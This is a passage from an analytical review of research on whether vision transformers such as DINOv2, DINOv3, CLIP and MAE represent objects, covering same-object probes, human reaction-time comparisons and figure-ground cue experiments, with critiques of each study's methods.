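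The comparison doesn't isolate the training objective. DINOv2 learned from a much larger set of images than the ImageNet-trained networks. It also processed each test image whole, at 518 pixels. For CLIP, Li and colleagues enlarged the image to that size and cut it into several 224-pixel crops, which the network processed separately. The baseline of always answering "different" stayed at 72.6 percent, which suggests that the test still included pairs from different crops. If so, the probe had to judge some pairs of patches that had never exchanged information. In an appendix to the preprint, CLIP scored 84.8 percent on its own coarser grid, above the supervised network's score in the table, so the order of those two networks may not mean much.

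### The ranking that changed between versions

Li and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 28 October 2025 and the current version on 21 January 2026. The same three numbers appear in both versions, but for different networks.

| Network | First version (%) | Current version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.2 | 82.9 |
| MAE | 82.9 | 76.3 |
| Supervised | 76.3 | 84.2 |

In the first version of *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, the weak case was supervised training; in the current version, it is MAE. The NeurIPS proceedings match the current version, but the conference's web page still has the old abstract, which lists MAE among the successes and the supervised network as the failure.

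Li and colleagues do not explain the change in either the current preprint or the proceedings. Since the numbers stayed the same and only the names moved, the most likely cause is a labelling mistake in the first version. In the conclusion of the current preprint, they still cite "comparisons with supervised models" as evidence that networks acquire binding through training, a phrase that fits the old ranking better.

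Singal's results independently support MAE's place in the current ranking. On COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, the probe reached an AUC of 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for MAE. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random same-object pair above a random different-object pair, so guessing would give 0.5. Singal tested only one layer of each network and no supervised network, so these results can't confirm the other half of the swap.

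Both versions of the abstract conclude that binding is "an ability acquired through specific pretraining objectives". In the first, the division was between self-supervised networks and one trained on labels. This seemed reasonable because information about which visible patches belong to the same object would help MAE fill in a hidden patch, while a classifier might recognise a dog from its nose alone.

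In the current version, Li and colleagues give reasons for the opposite ranking. They suggest that ImageNet labels help because they usually name the main object in an image, that captions help CLIP by naming objects, and that DINO learns features that persist across different views of the same object. These ideas are also sensible, but none explains why training a model to fill in hidden patches fails to produce the same signal.

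If either ranking could be explained by a plausible story, then a story's fit with the observed ranking is only weak evidence for it, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same caution applies to the natural abstraction hypothesis. MAE's high score in the first version would have looked like convergence between very different objectives, and its low score now looks like support for the idea that object grouping comes from matching crops. But the supervised network and CLIP do well without DINO's crop-matching loss, so that idea doesn't fully explain the results either. One could propose that any objective based on a summary of the whole image is enough, since MAE is the only one of the four networks trained without one. That proposal would need to be tested on networks other than these four.

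### The binding subspace

Li and colleagues also tried to locate the signal within the patch vectors. They assume that a patch's vector h is a sum, h = f + f′, where f describes what the patch looks like in context and f′, the binding vector, encodes which other patches it belongs with. Matching patches on two identical cars should have nearly the same f, so subtracting one patch's vector from the other's should cancel the appearance and leave the difference between the two binding vectors.

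Li and colleagues placed four identical cars, A to D, in one image and aligned them with the patch grid so that every patch of one car had an exact match in the others. They then subtracted car A's patch vectors from the matching vectors of B, C and D. The differences formed three cleanly separated clusters, one for each of the other cars, along the first three principal components, which are the directions in which the data vary most. They conclude that the binding signal occupies a low-dimensional subspace, meaning that a few directions in the vector space are enough to represent it.

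The clusters show that matching patches of two cars differ in a consistent way, but the cars also differ consistently in position. If car B is ten patches to the right of car A, for example, that offset is the same for every matching pair. A network that encoded only position could therefore produce similar clusters. The derivation includes any difference due to position in the binding vector, so this experiment can't distinguish binding from position.

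It also does not show how many dimensions a realistic scene would need. The centres of three clusters always lie in a plane, so three tight clusters will look low-dimensional whatever produced them. Photographs with many kinds of object would be a better test, but their patches rarely match exactly. Li and colleagues therefore used the trained quadratic probe to extract the binding vectors in their later experiments.

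### Whether the network uses the signal

If a network uses the same-object signal to direct attention, patches that the probe groups together in one layer should attend to each other more in the next. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.163 and 0.201 in two middle layers on a test picture of cars, which account for about 3 to 4 percent of the variation in attention weights. Such correlations would also appear if nearby patches tended both to attend to each other and to belong to the same object. The abstract's claim that the signal "actively guides attention" therefore goes further than this evidence.

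The ablations are a stronger test because they change the network. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues isolated each patch's binding vector and shuffled these vectors among the image's patches. In a separate condition, they aimed for the opposite effect by using the true object outlines to move each binding vector towards the average for its object. They then trained new segmentation heads on the altered vectors. Semantic segmentation labels each patch by class, while instance segmentation also separates individual objects. The scores below are mean IoU in percent, and a lower DINO loss is better.

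| Change to the binding vectors | Semantic score | Instance score | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

A full shuffle lowered the instance score by 7.0 points and the semantic score by 4.9, as one would expect if the binding vectors matter most for telling objects apart. But moving almost any useful information to the wrong patches would hurt segmentation. Li and colleagues do not report the natural control, which is to shuffle an equally large part of the vectors that the probe does not read.

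The gains from averaging are harder to interpret because the true outlines give the segmentation head part of the answer. Even with that information, the instance score rose by only 1.9 points, and the semantic score fell by 0.6 when the average fully replaced the original vectors.

Fully shuffling the binding vectors across patches raised the DINO loss by 9 percent. Li and colleagues measured only the loss on the whole-image summary, not DINOv2's patch-level loss. The increase is the best evidence that the network itself uses something in these vectors, since nobody retrained it to use them. It shows that later layers depend on which patch carries which vector. They might do so because the vectors mark objects, or because the vectors also carry information about class and position, which the probe uses.

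A more specific experiment would shuffle binding vectors within each object and, separately, swap them between objects while keeping the distances and classes similar. If the later layers depend on information about which patches belong together, the swaps between objects should do much more damage than the shuffles within them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and does not isolate what the signal contributes. *I Walk the Line* (2026), a related paper, identifies attention heads that follow contours across patch borders and links them to the production of binding vectors.

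### What training on human outlines leaves open

The probe learns what counts as an object from ADE20K's annotations. Its accuracy shows that a fairly simple function can recover the annotators' groupings from the patch vectors. It doesn't show that the network would divide the scene the same way without a probe trained on those annotations.

If the annotators had instead outlined each dog together with its shadow, a probe trained on those outlines might have decoded them nearly as well, because the network also has to encode a good deal about shadows. The objects people label would stand out only if a probe recovered them more accurately, or from fewer examples, than other groupings of similar size and shape. Li and colleagues did not test any such groupings.

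Singal's result on parts has the same problem. The probe grouped a part, such as a mug's handle, with the rest of the object as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. Singal concludes that the model does not represent the part as a separate object. But the probe was trained on outlines of whole objects, so it may have reproduced the annotators' choice to outline the whole mug. A probe trained on outlines of parts might separate the handle from the mug using the same vectors.

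Measures with less human input are closer to the network's own grouping. In the proceedings, Li and colleagues tried cosine similarity, the plain dot product and the query-key comparison from the network's next attention layer, fitting only a single constant for each. All three did worse than the quadratic probe on DINOv2-Large. They take this as evidence that the probe finds object structure beyond similarity and attention. It also means that the network's own comparisons match the annotators' objects less closely than the comparison the probe learned from those annotations.

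Rawlekar and colleagues compute similarity maps without using outlines, but their method only separates foreground from background. Neither approach shows whether a network's own groupings resemble those people make in a scene. Testing this requires comparing similarities between patches, computed without additional training, with people's judgements of whether two points belong to the same object.

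## Human reaction times when judging whether two dots share an object

People can say whether two points in a photograph lie on the same object, and how long they take roughly indicates how hard the question was. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues used such judgements to test DINO in *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* (2023). The same group presented a larger experiment, with nine networks, at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2026. DINOv3 best predicted which pairs of points people would be slow to judge, but it still missed much of the pattern in their reaction times.

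### The two-dot task

In each trial, participants see an everyday scene from COCO with two dots on it, one of which is always at the centre. They keep their eyes on the central dot so that the reaction time doesn't include an eye movement to the second dot, and press one button for "same object" or another for "different objects".

The second dot is either close to the first or far from it (3 or 6 degrees of visual angle in the 2023 experiment), and either on the same object or on another one, which makes four conditions. For the 2026 experiment, the group chose 255 photographs with a clearly annotated object in the centre and made one trial per condition from each, for a total of 1,020 trials. They tested 72 students, and about 18 of them judged each trial. The students' answers matched COCO's outlines 90 percent of the time, ranging from 89 to 92 percent across conditions.

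The students answered faster when the dots were on the same object, an effect psychologists call the same-object advantage. A greater distance between the dots slowed them only on same-object trials.

One explanation is that attention starts at the first dot and spreads gradually through the object. Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, tested this idea with line drawings. In their growth-cone model, attention moves in steps, and each step is as wide as the largest circle that fits inside the outline at that point. Attention therefore crosses broad regions quickly and narrow ones slowly:

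reaction time = constant + C × number of steps on the quickest path

For two adjacent wedges, the model explained 72 percent of the variance in reaction times, compared with 49 percent for the straight-line distance between the dots. Each step took about 22 milliseconds.

Cueing experiments provide similar evidence. If a flash marks one end of a bar, people respond faster to a target at the other end of that bar than to an equally distant target on a neighbouring bar. Jeurissen and colleagues found that this advantage peaked 344 milliseconds after the flash for broad bars and 463 milliseconds after it for narrow ones, as the growth-cone model predicts. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* describes further evidence from earlier recordings, in which neurons in the visual cortex raised their firing rate step by step as an object was grouped.

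Reaction time is therefore a finer measure than an outline, which shows only that two points belong together, because it reflects how much work it took to see that.

The growth-cone model uses only an object's outer contour, and for colour pictures it did no better than simpler models. In a photograph of a lemur, the stripes divide the tail into closed compartments, but people still see one tail. A model for photographs needs some other way to group regions.

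### The 2023 model of spreading attention

The 2023 model takes this information from DINO's affinity maps. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) introduced the approach, which works as follows:

1. Start with the patch under the central dot and add the patches whose last-layer keys are similar enough to its own.
2. Average the affinity maps of all the patches in the region so far, and add the patches that pass the threshold on this average map. The region has to stay connected.
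3. Lower the threshold slightly and repeat.

The predicted reaction time is the number of steps before the region reaches the second dot. No part of the procedure is trained on human responses.

On same-object trials, the model needed more steps to reach far dots than close ones, and the 42 participants also took longer for the far dots. But this is a weak test, because a connected region growing outward from the centre will usually reach a dot at 3 degrees before one at 6 degrees, even if the similarities have little to do with objects.

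A better test would be whether the model predicts which far dots take people longest to judge. Adeli and colleagues left predictions for individual trials to future work, along with the "different" trials, in which the dots are on separate objects. "Different" trials are awkward for a spreading model because attention that stays on the first object never reaches the second dot, so the model needs an extra rule for when to stop.

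### Two readouts and a noise ceiling

In 2026 the group replaced the spreading procedure with a readout, a small trained network that takes as input the vectors of the two patches under the dots. They trained two versions of the readout for each vision network.

The first version of the readout classifies two dots as being on the same object or different ones, much like Li and colleagues' same-object probe. It was trained on about 30,000 trials made with COCO photographs and outlines. Its accuracy was 91.9 percent with DINOv3's vectors, 89.0 with DINOv2's, 80.7 with MAE's, 76.5 with DINO's, and 72.2 and 70.6 with those of the two supervised ViTs. MAE beat both supervised ViTs, although it came last in Li and colleagues' current ranking. DINOv3's score is slightly above the students' 90 percent, but the readout was trained on thousands of COCO outlines, and the students had no such training.

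The second version predicts the students' average reaction time on each trial. It has more than a million adjustable weights and at most 1,020 reaction times to learn from, so it could easily memorise them. The group therefore used nested cross-validation, which scores the readout only on trials it was not trained on. They set aside some of the trials for scoring, divided the remaining trials again to choose the training settings, and then repeated the process with different trials set aside.

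They measured success by the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual reaction times, which is 1 if both put the trials in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Even a very good model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because averages over 18 people are noisy. To estimate the noise, the group randomly split the students into two halves 20 times and found that the halves' average reaction times correlated at 0.42. They called this figure the noise ceiling and divided each network's correlation with the half-group averages by it. The last column below uses a different divisor, explained after the table. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring regions and has no attention layers.

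| Network | Correlation with half the students | Divided by 0.42 | Divided by 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT | 0.348 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| DINOv2 ViT | 0.324 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | 0.321 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| MAE ViT | 0.313 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DINO ViT | 0.298 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Supervised ViT, ImageNet-1k | 0.249 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Supervised ViT, ImageNet-21k | 0.247 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | 0.235 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
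| Supervised ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | 0.197 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The correlation of 0.42 measures how well one noisy group of students predicts another. A model that knew the true average reaction time for every trial would exceed 0.42, because its predictions would contain no noise. A score of 0.83 is therefore further from the limit than it sounds.

Suppose the true times have variance V across trials and the noise in each half's average has variance N. The two halves then correlate with each other at V/(V + N). A perfect model would predict the true times, which correlate with either half at √(V/(V + N)). If the halves correlate at 0.42, a perfect model would therefore correlate with either half at √0.42 ≈ 0.65. (This holds exactly for ordinary correlations and roughly for rankings.) So DINOv3 predicts half of the students 83 percent as well as the other half does, but only 54 percent as well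 as a perfect model would. The networks keep the same order, but the remaining gap is much larger than the published 83 percent implies.

DINOv3's predictions correlated with the students' reaction times within each of the four conditions, at 0.32 to 0.43, so the overall correlation doesn't come only from "same" answers being faster than "different" ones.

It is less clear that the predictions depend on comparing the two patches. The group repeated the reaction-time test with a linear readout, and the ranking of the nine networks did not change. They take this as evidence that the differences come from the networks' vectors, not the readout's power.

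But a linear readout, like the linear probe discussed earlier, cannot compare the two patches. It can still do well here because each patch vector carries information about the rest of the image and the first dot always lies on the central object. If the second patch's vector shows that the patch belongs to the main object, the answer is "same". So the networks and the students may agree mostly about what the main object is, and less about whether two arbitrary points belong to the same object. Placing the first dot on small objects near the edge of the image would help distinguish these two kinds of agreement.

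### Scoring the affinity maps directly

The group calculated the object-centric score without the readout. For each trial, they used the patch tokens from the network's last layer to compute the affinity map of the patch under the central dot. They then gradually lowered a similarity threshold. At each threshold, they recorded the share of the object's patches above it (the true positive rate) and the share of all other patches above it (the false positive rate).

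Plotting the first rate against the second gives an ROC curve. The group averaged the rates over all trials and used the area under the resulting curve (AUC) as the network's score. For a single image, the AUC is the chance that a random patch on the object is more similar to the starting patch than a random patch outside the object is.

In the toy image of a dog on grass, the body is more similar to the head than either grass patch is, so the head's map scores 1 (leaving out the head itself). Adding a large number to each patch to encode its row makes the grass beside the head the most similar patch, followed by the body and then the other grass patch. The body now ranks above only one of the two grass patches, so the score drops to 0.5, no better than guessing.

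DINOv3 had the highest object-centric score, closely followed by DINOv2. MAE scored in the middle, and the supervised networks scored lower. Across the nine networks, the object-centric score correlated at 0.95 with how well the network predicted human reaction times.

The two tests measure different things, so DINOv3 can rank first on the object-centric score even though Lin and colleagues found that its affinity maps located objects much worse than DINO's. Lin and colleagues compared keys and had to find the object without a hint. The object-centric score compares the last layer's output tokens, starting from a point known to be on the object.

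The correlation of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because two clusters of points can produce a high correlation even if the two measures are unrelated within each cluster. The five networks trained without labels all predict reaction times better than the four supervised ones, and most of them also have higher object-centric scores. Within the label-free group, the relationship reverses at least once, since MAE has a lower object-centric score than the self-distilled networks but predicts reaction times slightly better than the original DINO.

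The networks are also closely related. *DINOv3* (2025) describes using DINOv2 to help select the training images and training the smaller DINOv3 networks, including the ConvNeXt, to imitate one very large ViT. The DINOv3 ConvNeXt therefore shows that a network without attention can hold this kind of object structure, but not that it would develop that structure without a ViT as its teacher.

Using only the last layer may also put the supervised networks at a disadvantage, because DeiT-III's attention matched objects much better in a middle block than in the last one.

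The photographs make the task easier too. Each has a clear central object that COCO's annotators had outlined, and the students almost always agreed with the outlines. The experiment provides little evidence about cases where people disagree, such as whether a coat and the person wearing it are one object. It also doesn't rule out that the networks learned what photographers tend to put in the middle.

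### Copying DINOv3's similarities into other networks

The networks differ in training data, objective and much else, so a correlation across them can't show what makes one network more human-like. The group therefore changed only the similarities between patches inside the supervised networks.

They used the Gram matrix, a table of the cosine similarity between every pair of patches in an image. If each row of a matrix X is one patch's vector, scaled to length 1, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ. Each of its rows is the affinity map of one patch. For the toy image it looks like this:

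| | Head | Body | Upper grass | Lower grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Body | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Upper grass | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Lower grass | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The dog and the grass appear as two blocks of high values in the Gram matrix. Rotating every vector in the same way leaves this matrix unchanged, so two networks can have the same Gram matrix but quite different vectors.

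DINOv3's developers had already used this property. During the training of their largest model, image classification kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps as unrelated patches became more similar. *DINOv3* describes the remedy, Gram anchoring, which adds the loss

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where S is the network in training and G is an earlier version of it whose similarities were still clean. The norm adds up the squared differences over all pairs of patches. On ADE20K, a linear segmentation head improved from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier version processed larger images.

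For the human comparison, the group retrained only the last block of four supervised networks, two ViTs and two ConvNeXts, to classify ImageNet images while also matching the Gram matrix of the base-size DINOv3 ViT. The readout's accuracy on "same or different" rose by about 8 to 18 points for all four. On the scale that divides by 0.42, the match with human reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for one ViT and to 0.70 for the other, and the ConvNeXts improved by less. Retraining without the Gram loss gave the same ImageNet accuracy.

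In a control experiment, the group retrained the last block of the two ViTs to match DINOv3's class token instead. The match with human reaction times stayed at 0.59 for one model and fell from 0.59 to 0.58 for the other. So using DINOv3 as a teacher isn't enough to improve the match, and it matters what the student has to copy.

This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the network became better at predicting human reaction times after its patch similarities changed, while its earlier layers and classification accuracy stayed the same. Retraining one block brought the supervised ViTs up to about the level of the original DINO.

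The class-token control is too weak to support the group's conclusion that patch similarity specifically is responsible for the effect. The readout uses the patch tokens, but training the student to match the class token gives those tokens no direct target. If the class token dilutes information about objects, as Rawlekar and colleagues argue, it was also unlikely to transfer much of that information. A closer control would have the student copy DINOv3's individual patch vectors, or a Gram matrix in which nearby patches are similar but object borders are in the wrong places.

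Two patches can also be similar in the Gram matrix because they share a texture, a category or a position rather than an object, and copying the matrix copies all of these similarities. The effects of copying may also depend on the networks involved. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested Gram anchoring with a DINO model as the reference. This mainly helped a base-size ViT match corresponding points between views, while in a large ViT it mainly made pixel properties easier to decode from deep layers. The reaction-time experiment used only one reference network, so it can't show whether similarities from another source would have the same effect.

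The experiment provides mixed evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The supervised ViTs became more human-like by copying DINOv3, so their improvement isn't a case of different learners independently arriving at the same objects.

However, the group retrained only the last block, whose input comes entirely from layers trained on labels. Those layers must already have carried enough information for a single block to produce similarities closer to DINOv3's, which fits the DeiT-III result.

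The group could test this by giving the last block a different target, the Gram matrix from one of the supervised network's own middle layers. If the network's match with human reaction times rose about as much as before, the useful similarities would have come from training on labels rather than from DINOv3.

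## Figure and ground in 25 vision transformers: which shape cues carry over

The two-dot experiments measured how well DINOv3 predicts people's reaction times, but not which features of a photograph the model and people use to pick out objects. A network might pick out a dog by the texture of its fur while a person uses the outline, and the two would still agree on most photographs. For over a century, psychologists have studied which features people use, often with abstract shapes so that viewers can't rely on recognising the object.

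### What makes a region look like the figure

The best-known example is a picture that the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin devised around 1915. People see either a white vase or two black faces in profile, but not both at once. The border between black and white stays the same, but it gives a shape to only one side at a time. That side is the figure, and it appears to lie in front. The other side is the ground, which seems to continue behind the figure.

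Rubin and the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive organised wholes rather than sums of separate sensations, looked for properties that make people see a region as the figure. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) lists the classic ones as small area, surroundedness (the other region encloses it), convexity (its outline bulges outwards) and symmetry. In the 1950s, Wolfgang Metzger added parallelism, where two edges of a region run alongside each other.

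The Gestalt psychologists held that the brain has innate rules for separating figure from ground, which reflect the world in which human vision evolved. Wilhelm Wundt and others attributed figure and ground entirely to past experience. Against this, the Gestalt psychologists pointed out that people easily see the shape of an unfamiliar object.

### Measuring the cues in natural scenes

If the rules reflect the world, we should be able to measure them there. Egon Brunswik, another psychologist, proposed this in the 1950s and tried it on a small scale. Fowlkes, Martin and Malik measured the rules in 200 photographs in *Local figure-ground cues are valid for natural images* (2007).

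Ten people marked which side of each border was the figure. Fowlkes and colleagues then compared the two sides at 50,000 points along the borders, looking only at a small window around each point. They defined a region's convexity as the fraction of pairs of its points that a straight line can join without leaving the region.

The figure tended to be the smaller, more convex and lower side, but each cue was weak. Telling figure from ground takes one bit of information. At one window size, convexity supplied 0.018 bits, relative size 0.047 and lower position 0.075. A model that combined all three picked the correct side at up to 74 percent of points, while two people agreed with each other at 96 percent.

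People made the labels, and their judgements may depend on these same cues, so the result is partly circular. *Natural-Scene Statistics Predict How the Figure–Ground Cue of Convexity Affects Human Depth Perception* (Burge, Fowlkes and Banks, 2010) addresses this by examining the depth on either side of borders in natural scenes.

The origin of the cues matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If convex regions tend to lie in front, any learner that sees enough scenes could discover the cue independently, whereas we would not expect a network trained on photographs to share a preference that came only from a quirk of the human brain. Fowlkes and colleagues did not measure symmetry or parallelism, so their data give no particular reason to expect networks to learn those cues.

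### Moving a probe from photographs to invented shapes

A team from universities in Canada and California tested 25 networks for these cues in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026). The networks cover all four common kinds of training objective. Twelve of the models appear in both a base and a large size.

The team trained probes on MSRA-10K, a collection of photographs that each show one dominant object. For a patch with vector f, the probe computes

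P(figure) = σ(w · f + b)

and counts the patch as figure if the result exceeds 0.5. A linear probe can't tell whether two patches share an object, but it can work here because "figure" or "ground" is a label for a single patch. The team left out patches that straddle the border.

A probe trained on photographs could use any feature common in foreground objects, such as fur, sharp focus or a central position. The team therefore tested each probe, without retraining it, on pictures that lack some of these features. Replacing a dog's fur with a random texture should greatly reduce the accuracy of a probe that depends on fur, but should have little effect on one that depends on the outline. A patch from the middle of the altered dog contains nothing but random texture, so its vector can mark it as figure only if the patch has received information about the outline from other patches.

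Three baselines show what simpler explanations would predict:

- **Location.** This baseline labels each patch position by how often it belonged to the foreground in the training photographs. It is right for 79.8 percent of patches, because photographers tend to put the object near the middle.
- **Random networks.** The team also trained probes on untrained copies of the networks. These did much worse than probes on the trained networks, so the architecture alone does not explain the results.
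- **Region rules.** These rules receive the true regions and choose the figure by its area, its overlap with the image centre or its distance from the centre. They imitate a network that divides the image by texture and then guesses.

The team chose each network's layer by its performance on photographs before scoring the other images.

### Replacing the textures

On new photographs, the probes classified 95.8 to 98.2 percent of patches correctly. The team then kept the outlines but filled figure and ground with random textures or plain colours. In some versions they swapped the two fillings, and in others they split the figure with a straight line and filled each half differently.

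Several networks lost almost no accuracy. The probe for the large BEiT-3 went from 98.1 to 98.6 percent, and the one for the large CLIP from 97.0 to 96.6. The large DeiT-III scored highest on photographs but fell from 98.2 to 94.6, which tripled its error rate. FlexiViT-Base, another supervised network, fell furthest, from 95.8 to 85.8. Apart from DeiT-III, the supervised networks lost the most, and they did worse on plain colours than on textures.

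The area rule, which presumably picks the smaller region, scored 94.4 percent on the same images. Nine of the 25 networks scored lower, including the original DINO (93.9) and the base-size DINOv2 (93.3). According to the paper's introduction, all the networks clearly outperform the rules based on area and location, but the results in its appendix contradict this for these nine. Although the rule has the advantage of being given the true regions, the result leaves open whether these networks use anything about shape beyond size, which is itself one of the classic cues. The objects also remain recognisable from their silhouettes, as with a dog's outline filled with gravel.

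The experiment bears on an older debate about whether networks rely on texture or shape. According to the summary in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026), early studies found that convolutional networks favoured local patterns over overall shape, while later evidence on transformers points towards shape. The classic texture-bias experiments examined how networks recognise objects, not whether their patch vectors mark the foreground. A network could classify a dog by its fur and still encode the dog's region by its outline. The new results therefore count against the idea that networks ignore shape, but don't overturn the findings about classification. They show that shape is enough when texture is uninformative, but, as the team acknowledges, they don't show that the networks ignore texture in ordinary photographs.

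### One cue at a time

To remove recognisable silhouettes, the team generated abstract pictures for four cues and filled them with random textures and colours:

- **Surroundedness.** The background encloses a random shape, which covers either 8 to 25 percent of the image or 50 to 60 percent. The small shapes avoid the image centre, so size and position are poor guides.
- **Convexity.** A single parabola divides the image in two. The convex side covers either 20 to 30 percent of the image or 70 to 80 percent.
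- **Parallelism.** A winding stripe of constant width crosses the image.
- **Symmetry.** Three wavy vertical borders divide the image into four columns, and two neighbouring borders mirror each other.

The table gives the percentage of patches classified correctly, with medians calculated from the paper's appendix. The last column shows the best result from probes trained directly on each type of image.

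| Test images | Best network | Median network | Worst network | Best simple baseline | Best after direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.2 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 92.4 | 98.2 |
| Random textures | 98.6 | 95.4 | 85.8 | 94.4 | 99.7 |
| Surroundedness | 98.6 | 95.0 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 99.9 |
| Convexity | 73.0 | 63.2 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 97.7 |
| Parallelism | 65.2 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 62.7 | 91.8 |
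| Symmetry | 56.7 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 52.3 | 81.8 |

Surroundedness carries over best, and the result doesn't depend on labels. The seven networks trained without labels or captions (two sizes each of MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and one of DINO) scored between 91.8 and 96.8 percent. MAE's scores of 95.0 and 93.1 percent show that a network can acquire this cue without being trained to match crops.

Photographic framing remains a possible explanation. When a photographer fits a whole object into the picture, the background surrounds it. Surroundedness is therefore the cue that a model would learn most directly from such photographs, and both the networks and the probes learned from them.

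The preference for convex regions is weaker, but every network exceeded the simple baselines at least slightly. The probes were often confident when wrong, and on cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, 15 of the 25 did worse than the location baseline.

For parallelism, only the large versions of DINOv2 and BEiT-3 beat the area rule. The team notes that some networks prefer parallel edges more strongly in layers after the chosen one, which the simple rules would not explain. But the layer was chosen in advance to prevent picking a favorable one, and examining other layers after a weak result makes that possible again.

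Most networks scored close to chance on symmetry. The design of this test is also unclear, because the main text describes two symmetric columns as the figure, while an appendix caption mentions only one. Mirroring two neighbouring borders makes only the column between them symmetric, so it is hard to say what a perfect symmetry detector would have scored.

### Decodable cues that the probe barely uses

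Probes trained directly on the abstract pictures did much better than those trained on photographs. Accuracy on convexity rose from 73.0 to 97.7 percent for the large BEiT-3, and accuracy on symmetry rose from 50.2 to 79.4 percent for the large MAE. The patch vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about these shapes that the photograph-trained probes did not use. The team concludes that convexity, symmetry and parallelism are linked less strongly than surroundedness to figure-ground organization in these networks.

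That conclusion may reflect the probe more than the network. Suppose a patch vector has two entries. An enclosure entry averages +3 inside an enclosed region and −3 outside it. A convexity entry averages +1 on the convex side of a border and −1 on the concave side. Each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

In photographs where the figure is always both enclosed and convex, the best linear probe weights enclosure and convexity 3 to 1 and is right for 99.9 percent of patches. In a picture with a single curved border, neither side is enclosed, so the enclosure entry averages 0 and contributes only noise. The probe now scores

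Φ(1/√(3² + 1²)) ≈ 62 percent

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained on curved borders would ignore the enclosure entry and score Φ(1) ≈ 84 percent.

This imaginary network reproduces the pattern in the real results, with strong transfer for surroundedness, weak transfer for convexity and a large gain from direct training. It measures two properties of shape but has no variable for "figure". The probe combines the two properties into a figure-ground label because that combination predicts figure and ground in the photographs. A probe can therefore transfer well from photographs to abstract shapes even if the network has no figure-ground variable.

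Researchers could test whether such a variable exists by making the patches of one region more figure-like along the probe's direction w and checking whether later layers treat that region as the foreground. The team did not run this test. They note that a linearly decodable signal is in principle available to later attention layers, but draw no conclusions about whether it affects what the networks do.

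### Network size, training objective and layer

Across the twelve matched pairs, the large networks did significantly better than the base-size ones on photographs, random textures, surroundedness and parallelism, but not on convexity or symmetry. Some pairs were exceptions. On random textures, for example, the base-size MAE network scored 95.9 and the large one 94.7.

Supervised classifiers did significantly worse than the masked-image and image-text groups on random textures and convexity. But the masked-image group's high scores can't be credited to masked image modelling alone. One member, BEiT-3-Large, led on random textures, surroundedness and convexity, but it also learned from text, and the version in the study had been trained further on ImageNet labels. The two BEiT networks had been trained on labels too. MAE is a clearer test of masked image modelling, and it did well here despite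 its poor result on same-object pairs.

Figure-ground information typically peaked in the middle layers. In some networks it declined later, just as the overlap between attention and objects declined in DeiT-III. Probes on early layers were reasonably accurate on photographs but close to chance on the altered and abstract images. These probes had probably learned features that merely accompany the foreground in photographs. Their failure makes the success of later layers more meaningful, because it shows that accuracy on photographs doesn't guarantee transfer.

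### How people do on similar pictures

The team tested no human observers and describes the similarity to human vision as qualitative. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* (van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison. In that study, ten people viewed strips divided into regions of equal width. They saw 92 percent of enclosed regions as figures, compared with 87 percent of convex regions and 66.5 percent of symmetric regions. The effect of symmetry was not statistically significant.

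The networks show the same order, with surroundedness first, convexity second and symmetry last. Three cues can be ordered in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. *Perceptual representation and effectiveness of local figure–ground cues in natural contours* reports a similar result for borders taken from natural images, where closure predicted people's judgements but convexity and symmetry did not.

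Van Ham and colleagues also recorded from macaque monkeys. Neurons in the primary visual cortex fired more on average for enclosed regions than for open ones, and more for convex regions than for concave ones, but symmetry had no significant average effect. The monkeys were comparing the contrast of two small patterns, a task that did not depend on figure and ground. The differences were measurable in the firing rates without a trained probe. Because monkeys and humans inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, they are not independent cases of convergence.

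It is unclear whether the networks' indifference to symmetry makes them different from people, because experiments disagree about how much symmetry affects people. Wagemans and colleagues describe a 1976 study by Kanizsa and Gerbino in which people preferred convex regions just as strongly when the competing regions were symmetric. They also describe a 1994 experiment by Peterson and Gibson in which people saw the symmetric region as the figure about three quarters of the time. The 66.5 percent that van Ham and colleagues found could be a real effect that ten participants were too few to confirm.

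The human estimates range from no detectable effect to a moderate one, while the median network is at 51.1 percent. This is slight evidence against the networks being human-like. Its significance for the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on whether symmetric regions tend to lie in front in natural scenes. If they don't, we shouldn't expect a network trained on scenes to learn the cue, whether or not people use it.

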